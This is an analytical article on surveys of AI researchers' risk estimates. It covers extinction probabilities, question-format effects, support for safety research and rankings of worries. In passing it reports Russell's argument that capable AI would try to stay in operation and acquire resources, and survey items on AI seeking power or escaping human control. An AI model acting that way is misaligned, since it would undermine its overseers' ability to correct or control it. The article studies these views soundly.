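In October 2025 Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, and no replication appears to have come out since. No one seems to have tried the odds format on machine-learning researchers either. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to matter less for the tournament's experts, most of whom already had views on the topics, and for its superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the graduates was about six orders of magnitude, and one a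 thousand times smaller would still divide an estimate by 600, turning 5 percent into about 1 in 12,000.

### Dividing 100 percent among five outcomes

The format of the five-outcome question can also distort answers. Judged probabilities change with the list of options, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. People who have to divide 100 percent among several options tend to start near an equal split and adjust too little, so they give unlikely options more than they would if asked another way.

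An equal split across the five outcomes puts 20 percent on each, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A respondent who starts at 20 percent and adjusts down to 5 may still have adjusted too little. The list of options also affects the total for bad futures. If AI Impacts had listed extinction, permanent dictatorship and the collapse of civilization separately, their combined probability would probably have been higher than that of the single "extremely bad" option. If it had offered only "good", "neutral" and "bad", the survey would not have separated the worst cases from other bad outcomes.

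AI Impacts has used the same five outcomes in every wave, so the surveys contain no direct test of how much this matters. A rough calculation shows the size of effect that might be at work. The extinction-or-disempowerment question has no list, but it implicitly divides the future into two possibilities, catastrophe or no catastrophe, and an equal split between those is 50 percent each. Suppose the average respondent believes some probability p and answers with a mixture of p and the equal split, giving the split a weight w. If the two questions describe the same events, the 2023 means of 9 and 16.2 percent imply

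9 = (1 − w)p + 20w

16.2 = (1 − w)p + 50w

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 30w = 7.2, so w is 0.24 and p is about 5.5 percent. If this account is right, the format raised the mean answer to the five-outcome question from 5.5 to 9 percent and nearly tripled the mean answer to the other question.

The same calculation for 2022, when the means were 14 and 15.7 percent, gives a weight of only about 0.06 and an underlying belief of 13.6 percent. Researchers are unlikely to have become four times as prone to splitting probability equally among the options in fourteen months. Only 149 people answered the 2022 question with the 15.7 percent mean, and the two questions may not describe the same events. Partition dependence could explain why a question with five options produced a lower mean than a question with two implied options, but the surveys don't establish the size of the effect.

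### Fixing the outcome and the date

Other researchers have removed some of the ambiguity by asking about one outcome by a stated year. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the question did not include disempowerment. Superforecasters, who were chosen for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 0.38 percent. The median was 3 percent among AI experts, 2 percent among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 percent among 15 specialists in existential risk in general.

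The tournament included few AI experts, and the 95 percent confidence interval around their median ran from 0.49 to 10 percent. That interval includes ESPAI's 5 percent, so the tournament gives no firm evidence that a tighter question lowers AI specialists' answers. The superforecasters' interval, 0.10 to 0.75 percent, lies far below 5 percent. Since all the groups answered the same question, the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters comes from differences between the groups, not from the wording.

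The experts and superforecasters differed in more than their knowledge of AI. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money and attention into extinction risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been those most interested in extinction scenarios. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolve within about two years, and that record may be weak evidence of their skill at forecasting 2100.

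The tournament paid participants for persuading one another, but Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together forecasters who were concerned about AI and others who were skeptical, to find out why they disagreed. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups' estimates for existential catastrophe were roughly 20 percentage points apart.

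The skeptics' and the concerned group's estimates were closer when the question covered a broader outcome and a longer period. The skeptics gave a median 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major decline in population or very low self-reported well-being within a thousand years. ESPAI's questions mostly have no deadline and include outcomes short of extinction, so some respondents who give high estimates might answer like the skeptics if asked to forecast literal extinction by 2100.

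A newer survey asks about a death toll instead of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts in repeated waves. The wave that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

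| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These numbers are more useful than ESPAI's to someone who is concerned only with people alive today. The outcome is defined by deaths, so nobody has to guess how much of the probability belongs to disempowerment. The 2050 figures also concern a date that most people alive today can expect to see. The threshold is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, so without any assumption about extinction, a 1 percent chance by 2050 means at least 8 million expected deaths, and a 5 percent chance means at least 40 million.

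The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15 percent by 2100, compared with 10 percent for one caused by AI. The institute divided each person's AI estimate by their total estimate, and the median expert attributed 67 percent of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30 percent in the slow one. Experts who gave AI a large share wrote that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share considered the other dangers substantial in their own right.

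Since the answers depend on the scenario, a reader who wants a single probability must first decide how likely each scenario is. In an earlier LEAP report, the average expert estimated that 23 percent of the panel would say AI in 2030 most resembled the rapid scenario. The report misleadingly presented this figure as the probability of the scenario itself. According to a reader's comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the text after criticism. The two quantities can differ widely, since a person who is 90 percent sure that progress will fall short of the rapid scenario might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose it.

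The estimates for AI catastrophe now look like this:

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | extinction or disempowerment | no limit | 5% |
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | extinction or disempowerment | within 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| College graduates, percentages | extinction | 2100 | 2% |
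| College graduates, odds | extinction | 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | death of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | death of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 10% |

Most of these rows measure different things and are not directly comparable. The tournament's 3 percent and the panel's 10 percent come from different experts in different years and refer to different outcomes, and the panel's figure assumes rapid AI progress. The higher number is therefore not evidence that AI experts became more worried over those four years. The tournament's experts gave a 20 percent chance to a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which is more than the panel gave even assuming rapid AI progress. This suggests that the makeup of each group matters a good deal.

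Superforecasters do not always give lower numbers than experts. In the 2026 wave, they gave a 70 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62 percent and the public 35 percent. Their doubts in 2022 were about extinction, and they do not seem to think AI is harmless.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think better questions cannot make these estimates reliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic of a probability, and that all three fail for extinction by AI. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable set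 of past events. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the physics is well understood, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and how people govern it. The remaining method is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork expressed as a number.

In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. The written explanations contained no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. They were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

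A good track record does not solve the problem either, they argue, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize overestimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below a floor of 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor (ε) affects only a fraction ε of the questions. On those, it worsens that forecaster's logarithmic score by about ε, so the average loss per question is about ε², or one part in 10,000. Random variation in the scores hides a difference that small until there are roughly 1/ε⁴ questions, or 100 million. Under the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about a trillion.

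This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. A test made up only of rare events would reveal the flaw much sooner. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 events that practically never happen should expect about three to occur, with only about a 5 percent chance that none does. A few hundred suitable questions would therefore raise serious doubts about that forecaster. But the results would apply to forecasts of extinction by AI only if the questions were about similar events, and Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection is that nothing resembles it.

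They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a technology that powerful can easily seem dangerous. Combining many forecasts does not correct a bias that the forecasters share. They think policymakers should disregard surveys that simply aggregate researchers' guesses.

Molly Hickman, a coauthor of the tournament paper who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, disagrees. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events are useful in general and can be useful for policy, as a complement to scenario planning and qualitative forecasts rather than a replacement. Stating beliefs as numbers makes it possible to see who keeps predicting AI progress correctly. That is a good reason to collect forecasts, but it is a weaker defense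 of extinction estimates, because accuracy about next year's AI systems is little evidence of whether 0.4 or 5 percent is closer to the truth.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Yet the essay says that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this objection by placing the burden of proof on those who want the state to limit people's freedom. They argue that a liberal government should not impose such limits on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

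That defense applies to coercion by governments, while the argument about longtermism is mostly about what a person may reasonably treat as a priority. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object to companies and other private decision makers using these forecasts. A donor or a student choosing a career doesn't need a justification that would satisfy every reasonable citizen, but they still have to decide how much to trust a guess.

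In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace describes the numbers as rough estimates and says they are often a reason for urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than for action on the exact figures. Grace sees their value in refuting the once common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Grace adds that policymakers have to guess, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on some view of its benefits and harms.

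The two sides disagree less about what to do than their tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They think restricting AI development fails that test. More AI safety research would arguably pass it, because unreliable systems cause harm even if they could never cause extinction.

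## What researchers mean when they ask for more safety research

The argument about longtermism relies on both the risk estimates and the finding that about 70 percent of researchers want society to give AI safety research more priority. The survey question behind that finding leaves open what counts as safety research, who should pay for it and what should get less in return, even though it sounds simpler than a question that asks for a probability.

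### The question and its definition

ESPAI asks "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", and tells respondents to answer "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The five answers range from "much less" to "much more". The survey defines safety research as research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", which excludes work that reduces risk only as a by-product of improving systems. For example, if a new translation model makes fewer dangerous mistakes with medical instructions simply because it translates better, the work on it counts as capabilities research.

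Respondents also see examples. In 2016 and 2022 there were four:

- work that makes machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness
- research on long-term existential risks from AI
- formal verification for AI, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI

Only the example about existential risks clearly concerns extinction. The example about public benefits hardly fits the definition, since it concerns increasing gains rather than reducing risks.

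In 2023 Grace and colleagues showed half of the respondents a fifth example of safety research, methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models. The two halves' answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is well within chance. Perhaps respondents already counted work on bias as safety research, or perhaps they reacted to the word "safety" and paid little attention to the list. Either way, someone who worries only about unfair hiring software could sincerely answer "much more". Removing the example about existential risks, or asking about those risks alone, would better show how much of the support comes from concern about extinction, but the published results include no such comparison.

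### Answers from 2016 to 2023

| Survey | Answers | Wanted more priority | Chose "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 167 | 49% | about 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | – | 68% | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | 263 | 68% | – |
| ESPAI 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | 34% |

AI Impacts reports that in 2023, 36 percent of respondents answered "more", 34 percent "much more", 22 percent "about the same", 6 percent "less" and 2 percent "much less". Its announcement of the 2024 results gives no figure for this question.

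Nearly all of the growth since 2016 was in the strongest answer. The appendix to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 wave, gives 35 percent for "more" and 12 percent for "much more". Over the next seven years the share answering "more" barely changed, while the share answering "much more" almost tripled and the share answering "about the same" fell from 41 to 22 percent. (The two 2016 figures add up to 47 percent, not 49. The later paper gives the higher total, and the difference is too small to matter.)

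The rise in support from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 167 answers in the first survey. The rise to 70 percent in 2023 could easily be noise. AI Impacts closed the 2022 survey in early August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the shift therefore came before the public alarm of 2023, which seems to have added little.

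The shift may even have been complete by 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports more results from the survey Baobao Zhang's team ran that year. The team asked how much AI safety should be prioritized "relative to today", on a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"), and 68 percent of respondents chose 1 or 2.

Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety differently, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Their definition lacks ESPAI's condition that the research should not mainly aim at better capabilities, so work on ordinary product quality, such as stopping a warehouse robot from dropping boxes, could qualify. In both 2019 and 2022, 68 percent of respondents wanted more safety research. Support was therefore common under two quite different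 definitions, but the matching figures don't show that opinion stayed the same between those years.

Thirty percent of the 2023 respondents did not ask for more safety research. Most of them wanted the present level to continue, and some of them may think that safety research deserves a high priority and already has one. Some reporting has made the agreement sound complete. TIME, for example, said in 2024 that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research".

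### More than now, more than other AI research, or more than other problems

A person who says that safety research should have more priority could mean that there should be more of it than there is now, that it matters more than other AI research, or that it matters more than other problems in the world, such as malaria or climate change. ESPAI's question measures only whether researchers want more of it than there is now.

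Whether respondents ask for more safety research depends on how much they think is already going on. Suppose one researcher thinks safety gets 1 percent of the effort in AI and should get 3 percent, while another thinks it gets 15 percent and should stay there. The first would answer "more" or "much more" and the second "about the same", although the second wants five times as much safety research. ESPAI does not ask respondents how much safety research they think is being done, so nobody can convert their answers into a desired amount.

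Researchers are asked whether they want more safety research than there is at present, which makes the trend more informative than it looks. Safety research grew a good deal between 2016 and 2023. If researchers had noticed this growth and had wanted the same amount of research throughout, fewer of them would have asked for more as time went on. Instead, many more did, so the amount they wanted probably grew faster than the amount they saw. This inference doesn't apply to researchers who paid no attention to the growth, and there may be many of them.

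Respondents also didn't have to consider what would be cut to make room for more safety research. The question was about what "society" should prioritize, which could mean government grants, spending by AI companies or the choices of individual scientists. People tend to agree with questions of this kind. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, majorities regularly say that the government spends too little on education, on health and on the environment, though these can't all be their top priority. ESPAI respondents might have supported safety research less if the money had to come from their own field's grants.

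An answer of "more" also doesn't identify which research should grow, and two ESPAI respondents who both answered "much more" might disagree widely about that. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of priorities in AI reliability and security, points out that earlier surveys either omit research priorities or measure attitudes to AI safety as a whole. Its organizers asked researchers in industry, academia and civil society to rate 105 areas of technical work, in 20 categories, for importance and tractability. They argue that without such a ranking, funders and newcomers may follow the best-known laboratories and currently fashionable approaches.

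ESPAI has no question about how AI safety ranks against the world's other problems. Someone could want society to double its spending on AI safety, from a very small base, and still think pandemics deserve fifty times as much.

### Russell's argument about alignment

A separate set of questions in ESPAI comes closer to comparing safety with other AI research. The questions are about an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and coauthor of the field's standard textbook. Respondents read a short version of the argument first.

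Russell worries about machines that make very good decisions, where "good" means that the decisions score highly on whatever objective people have given the machine. That objective may fail to match human values, which are hard to write down, and making the two match is known as the alignment problem. A capable enough machine will also try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Russell also points out that when a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. He compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system that manages a reservoir to produce as much electricity as possible, with nothing in its objective about fish, may drain the river below the dam.

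ESPAI then asks whether the argument identifies an important problem. Of the 1,322 people who answered in 2023, 41 percent called the problem "very important" and 13 percent placed it "among the most important problems in the field", for a total of 54 percent. Another 32 percent called it moderately important, and 14 percent said it was unimportant or not a real problem. Fifty-seven percent of respondents thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, while 13 percent thought it was easier or much easier.

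The remaining question is about how valuable it is to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI. The table gives the full distribution of the 1,321 answers from 2023, next to the figures in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* for 2016.

| Working on the problem today is | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| much more valuable | 1% | 9% |
| more valuable | 7% | 22% |
| as valuable | 28% | 39% |
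| less valuable | 41% | 22% |
| much less valuable | 22% | 8% |

A majority of researchers consider the alignment problem very important, but in 2023 just 31 percent rated work on it as more valuable than other AI work, and 30 percent rated it as less valuable. This is weak support for the idea that the field ranks safety first. It is also a large change from 2016, when 8 percent rated such work as more valuable and 63 percent as less valuable.

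Seventy percent of respondents want more safety research, while 69 percent do not think that work on alignment is more valuable than other AI research. These results are compatible and can be explained in several ways, although a researcher who thinks an extra month on alignment is worth as much as an extra month on anything else has no reason to move people into alignment.

The simplest explanation is that safety research, as ESPAI defines it, covers much more than Russell's problem. A respondent might want much more work on interpretability and bias but think that alignment already has enough people. Another possibility, which the question allows, is that respondents want society to spend more on safety without spending less on the rest of AI.

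Difficulty also matters, because an important problem can still be a poor use of a researcher's time if nobody knows how to make progress on it. Most respondents thought this problem was unusually hard. The word "today" may have lowered the answers too. In 2023, someone who expected HLMI in 2047, as forecast, might have preferred to leave the problem until researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous kind. That reason to wait has become weaker as AI has advanced, which may explain some of the change since 2016.

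AI Impacts appears to have divided the respondents between the two sets of questions. The question about priority received 1,329 answers and the one about Russell's argument received 1,322, for a total of 2,651, and Grace and colleagues report that 2,650 people finished the survey. If the respondents were divided, hardly anyone answered both questions, so the data can't show how an individual researcher would reconcile the two answers.

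### Speed of progress and the pursuit of AGI

A question that implies a trade-off gives a better idea of how strong the support for safety research is. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents what global rate of AI progress through 2028 would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". The survey told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about a rival getting ahead. Of the 675 who picked one of the five speeds, 4.8 percent chose "much slower", 29.9 percent "somewhat slower", 26.9 percent "current speed", 22.8 percent "somewhat faster" and 15.6 percent "much faster".

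About 35 percent preferred slower progress and 38 percent preferred faster progress. Chance could explain a gap of under 4 points in a group of this size, so the field was split about evenly. But three times as many people wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress.

If 70 percent want more safety research and only 35 percent want AI to slow down, then at least half of the people who want more safety research don't want a slowdown, provided that both groups are fair samples of the respondents. These people can still be sincere about safety. A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases may want it soon and also want it to be safe, and may think that progress in capabilities helps safety research. But their concern evidently isn't strong enough, or isn't of the right kind, to make them support a slowdown.

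That split may be out of date. In the 2026 survey that Sandle reported on, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But the question was worded differently, and respondents could favour this while still wanting fast progress on all other AI.

Many respondents also thought that other people's fears were mistaken. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent answered "almost entirely" and 44 percent "to a large extent", while only 17 percent answered "not much" or "hardly at all". Since 55 percent blamed misunderstanding and 70 percent wanted more safety research, at least a quarter of the field must hold both opinions. Such a person might think the usual stories about AI are confused and still want more work on the failures they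 see in their own systems.

In a survey for a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked whether designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits was a higher priority than directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Seventy-seven percent of respondents prioritized the balance of risks and benefits.

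The 77 percent result is stronger than ESPAI's 70 percent in one way, because respondents had to prioritize either an acceptable balance of risks and benefits or the pursuit of AGI. It is weaker in another, because hardly anyone opposes an acceptable balance, which includes the benefits. A researcher who thinks AGI might kill everybody would side with the 77 percent, but so would one who builds tools for reading X-rays, finds talk of AGI a distraction and has never worried about extinction. The result shows that most of the field does not regard AGI as a goal that justifies any risk, but it doesn't measure support for safety research as such.

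### How much AI research is about safety

Safety was a small part of AI research in the years when two thirds of researchers were asking for more of it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2 percent of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety. The field has changed a great deal since then, and the estimate depends on what counts as a safety paper. ESPAI's definition, which can include work on policy and bias, might produce a higher number.

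Because only 2 percent of AI papers were about safety, "more" is a modest request. Doubling that share to 4 percent could have satisfied everybody who answered "more". A respondent who answered "much more" might have had 10 percent in mind. A researcher could give either answer without thinking that safety is the most important subject in AI.

The survey question is about society's priorities rather than researchers' own, so the gap between 70 percent and 2 percent doesn't show hypocrisy. A specialist in computer vision can reasonably think that somebody else should do the work. Researchers may also get more grants, jobs and publications by working on other topics. Still, the low share is a reason not to treat the survey answer as a prediction of what researchers will do.

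It is unclear how many respondents knew that the share was so low. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate their familiarity with AI safety from 0 (hearing of the concept for the first time) to 4 (had worked on it), and found moderate familiarity on average. Respondents could have overestimated the amount of research if they judged it by the publicity about AI risk, and some who answered "about the same" might have asked for more if they had known the figure. Familiarity may also matter because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe.

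### Whether the people who fear extinction are the people who want more research

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same researchers' answers about extinction risk and about safety research. That comparison is needed to check whether researchers want more safety research because they fear extinction, as commentators usually imply by citing the two results together. AI Impacts' FAQ breaks down the risk estimates by how much thought respondents had given to the subject, but not by their support for safety research, and Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data deals with the forecasts of dates.

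The comparison would not be hard to make. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized 2023 data online, and most of the 1,329 people who answered the priority question must also have answered the five-outcome question, since nearly everybody did.

In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 70 percent wanted more safety research. The published totals give only a range for the overlap between these groups. Because the two shares add up to 128 percent, at least 28 percent of respondents must belong to both groups, and at most 58 percent can. That leaves between 12 and 42 percent of respondents who wanted more safety research but put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent.

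Somewhere between 17 and 60 percent of the respondents who wanted more safety research gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance. Of all respondents, 38 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and the share of all respondents who did so and also wanted more research could be anywhere from 8 to 38 percent. Sampling error could move all of these limits by a few points.

Respondents also had reasons besides extinction risk to want more safety research. In 2023, 912 of them estimated the chance that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 61 percent put the chance below 40 percent, and only 20 percent put it above 60 percent. Not knowing those reasons is a problem for a bank that has to justify refusing a loan, whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. ESPAI's examples of safety research include interpretability.

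ESPAI does not ask respondents why they want more safety research, so even a strong correlation between their extinction estimates and their support for that research would leave some doubt about motives. A researcher who gives extinction a high probability may also worry more than others about misinformation, surveillance and weapons, and any of these worries could be the reason for answering "much more".

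## How extinction ranks among researchers' worries about AI

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents whether each of eleven scenarios other than extinction deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, and the two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth.

### Eleven scenarios

The order in the table follows the share of respondents who answered "extreme".

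| Place | Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
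| 6 | Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse | over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% |
| 8 | People spend more time with AI systems and less with each other | over 30% |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI with the wrong goals gains great power and leaves people less say in decisions | over 30% |
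| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in life | over 30% |

Grace and colleagues show the results for the two wrong-goals scenarios only in a bar chart, but their other figures narrow the range. More than 30 percent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about each of the eleven scenarios, and only five scenarios reached 71 percent. According to an earlier version of the abstract, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, more than half of respondents were this concerned about six scenarios. Those six must include the five that reached 71 percent, so at most one of the two wrong-goals scenarios concerned a majority to that degree.

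The public shares researchers' leading worry about AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 people in which the most common concern was misleading video and audio deepfakes, shared by 85 percent of respondents.

None of the eleven scenarios mentions extinction, but a researcher who fears extinction from AI could have expressed that fear through any of three. The catastrophe in seventh place might kill everyone or only destroy a country's power grid. The loss of human control in tenth place resembles what ESPAI elsewhere calls disempowerment. Nearly three quarters of respondents were also seriously concerned about dangerous groups making things like engineered viruses, which could cause extinction.

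The thirty-year limit also matters because the period ends in 2053, six years after the date by which respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50 percent chance. Someone who expects HLMI in 2070 and fears what comes after it could sincerely answer "a little concern". Grace and colleagues also point out that a scenario may seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which reason applies.

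Another ESPAI question suggests that likelihood was part of it. Between 649 and 667 respondents judged how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. About 82 percent thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Many researchers apparently expect AI systems to surprise people but are less sure that the systems will seek power, which most scenarios for losing control of AI require.

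The results seem contradictory to thezvi, who argues that anyone who saw a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be extremely concerned about it. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more. Respondents may have expressed the concerns that are socially expected of them, or they may have been thinking of HLMI when they answered the questions about the long run and of the ordinary AI of the next few years when they answered the question about concern.

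Both explanations are plausible, but the published totals don't establish a contradiction. Respondents rated each scenario separately and didn't have to rank them. Everyone who gave extinction a 10 percent chance could have marked both deepfakes and badly set goals as extreme concerns, and deepfakes would still have come first if other respondents had marked only deepfakes. The order mostly shows how widespread each worry is, not which one a given person considers worst.

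### The University College London survey

A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the answers in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

The team drew its sample from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers. It collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language). These articles had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random 99,516 of them without offering payment. Between June 20 and July 22, 2024, 5,318 people completed the survey. The analysis covers the 4,260 who gave formal consent, about 4 percent of those invited.

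These respondents are a broader group than ESPAI's. They include scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it, although three quarters said their job mostly involves AI. About 77 percent worked at universities or research organizations. They came from 92 countries, led by the United States (25 percent), the United Kingdom (11 percent) and China (8 percent). The survey was only in English.

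The open question drew 3,718 answers. Malicious use was the most common worry, appearing in 10.6 percent of them, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and job loss (7.1 percent). Existential risk appeared in 3.4 percent, or roughly 126 answers, and ranked 16th among 50 categories. Alignment and control, a separate category, appeared in 4.0 percent.

O'Donovan and colleagues stress that "only 3%" of researchers put existential risk first, despite the attention it gets from the media and policymakers. The figure looks less striking given that no worry appeared in more than about a tenth of the answers. Existential risk came up about a third as often as the most common worry, and almost as often as inequality or the opacity of AI systems (3.8 percent each).

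### How the coding affects the 3 percent

The UCL team calculated percentages from thousands of free-text answers by sorting them into categories, a process called coding. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found the results unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 codes, which the team discussed and reduced to 51 before coding the rest by hand. Karanam, who did most of this work, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper reports no test of how often a second person would have assigned the same codes.

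An answer could receive up to three codes, so the published shares add up to about 137 percent. Someone who wrote that criminals will use fake voices to rob people might count under malicious use, misinformation and fraud. The 3.4 percent who mentioned existential risk therefore include people who also mentioned something else.

The share for any worry also depends on how finely the coders divided it. If they had split malicious use into crime, war and political repression, each part might have ended up close to existential risk. If they had merged malicious use with misuse, the combined category could have reached 20 percent. At least five codes cover fears about advanced AI itself:

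| Code | What the coders put there | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | whether AI follows human values and stays under human control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | the development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

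Together these shares come to 12 percent, which would be the size of the combined group if no answer had two of the codes. The group could be as small as 4 percent if everyone with one of the smaller codes also had the code for alignment and control. Some merging is reasonable, since ESPAI's extinction-or-disempowerment question combines two outcomes that the UCL team coded separately. But not everyone in this group fears a catastrophe. One answer under alignment and control concerns high-stakes decisions made with AI that may not share people's interests, which could refer to decisions in hospitals or courts.

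A fair comparison requires merging the other worries too. O'Donovan and colleagues combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and find at least one of them in nearly 25 percent of answers. Misinformation, manipulation, fraud, low-quality AI content and the difficulty of telling AI from human work together appear in at most about 13 percent. Merging related codes would move fears about advanced AI from 16th place to somewhere near misinformation, but still well below worries about how people use AI.

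Some fears of extinction may also be in the other categories. A respondent who wrote that terrorists will use AI to build a pandemic virus would probably have been coded under malicious use, although ESPAI's general version counts extinction by that route. However, the team's published example of malicious use is from someone who says explicitly that rogue superintelligence is not the worry.

The 3 percent share was about the same in universities and in industry, and more people worried about alignment or control. Karanam takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread beyond a niche in Silicon Valley, even though such fears remain a small part of researchers' worries.

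### Belief in AGI and the balance of benefits

Researchers' worries varied with whether they considered AGI inevitable. Of the UCL respondents, 51 percent agreed that it is, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent did neither. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 5 percent of those who considered AGI inevitable worried about "existential risk/alignment", compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was a more common worry among those who did not consider AGI inevitable (10 percent) than among those who did (2 percent).

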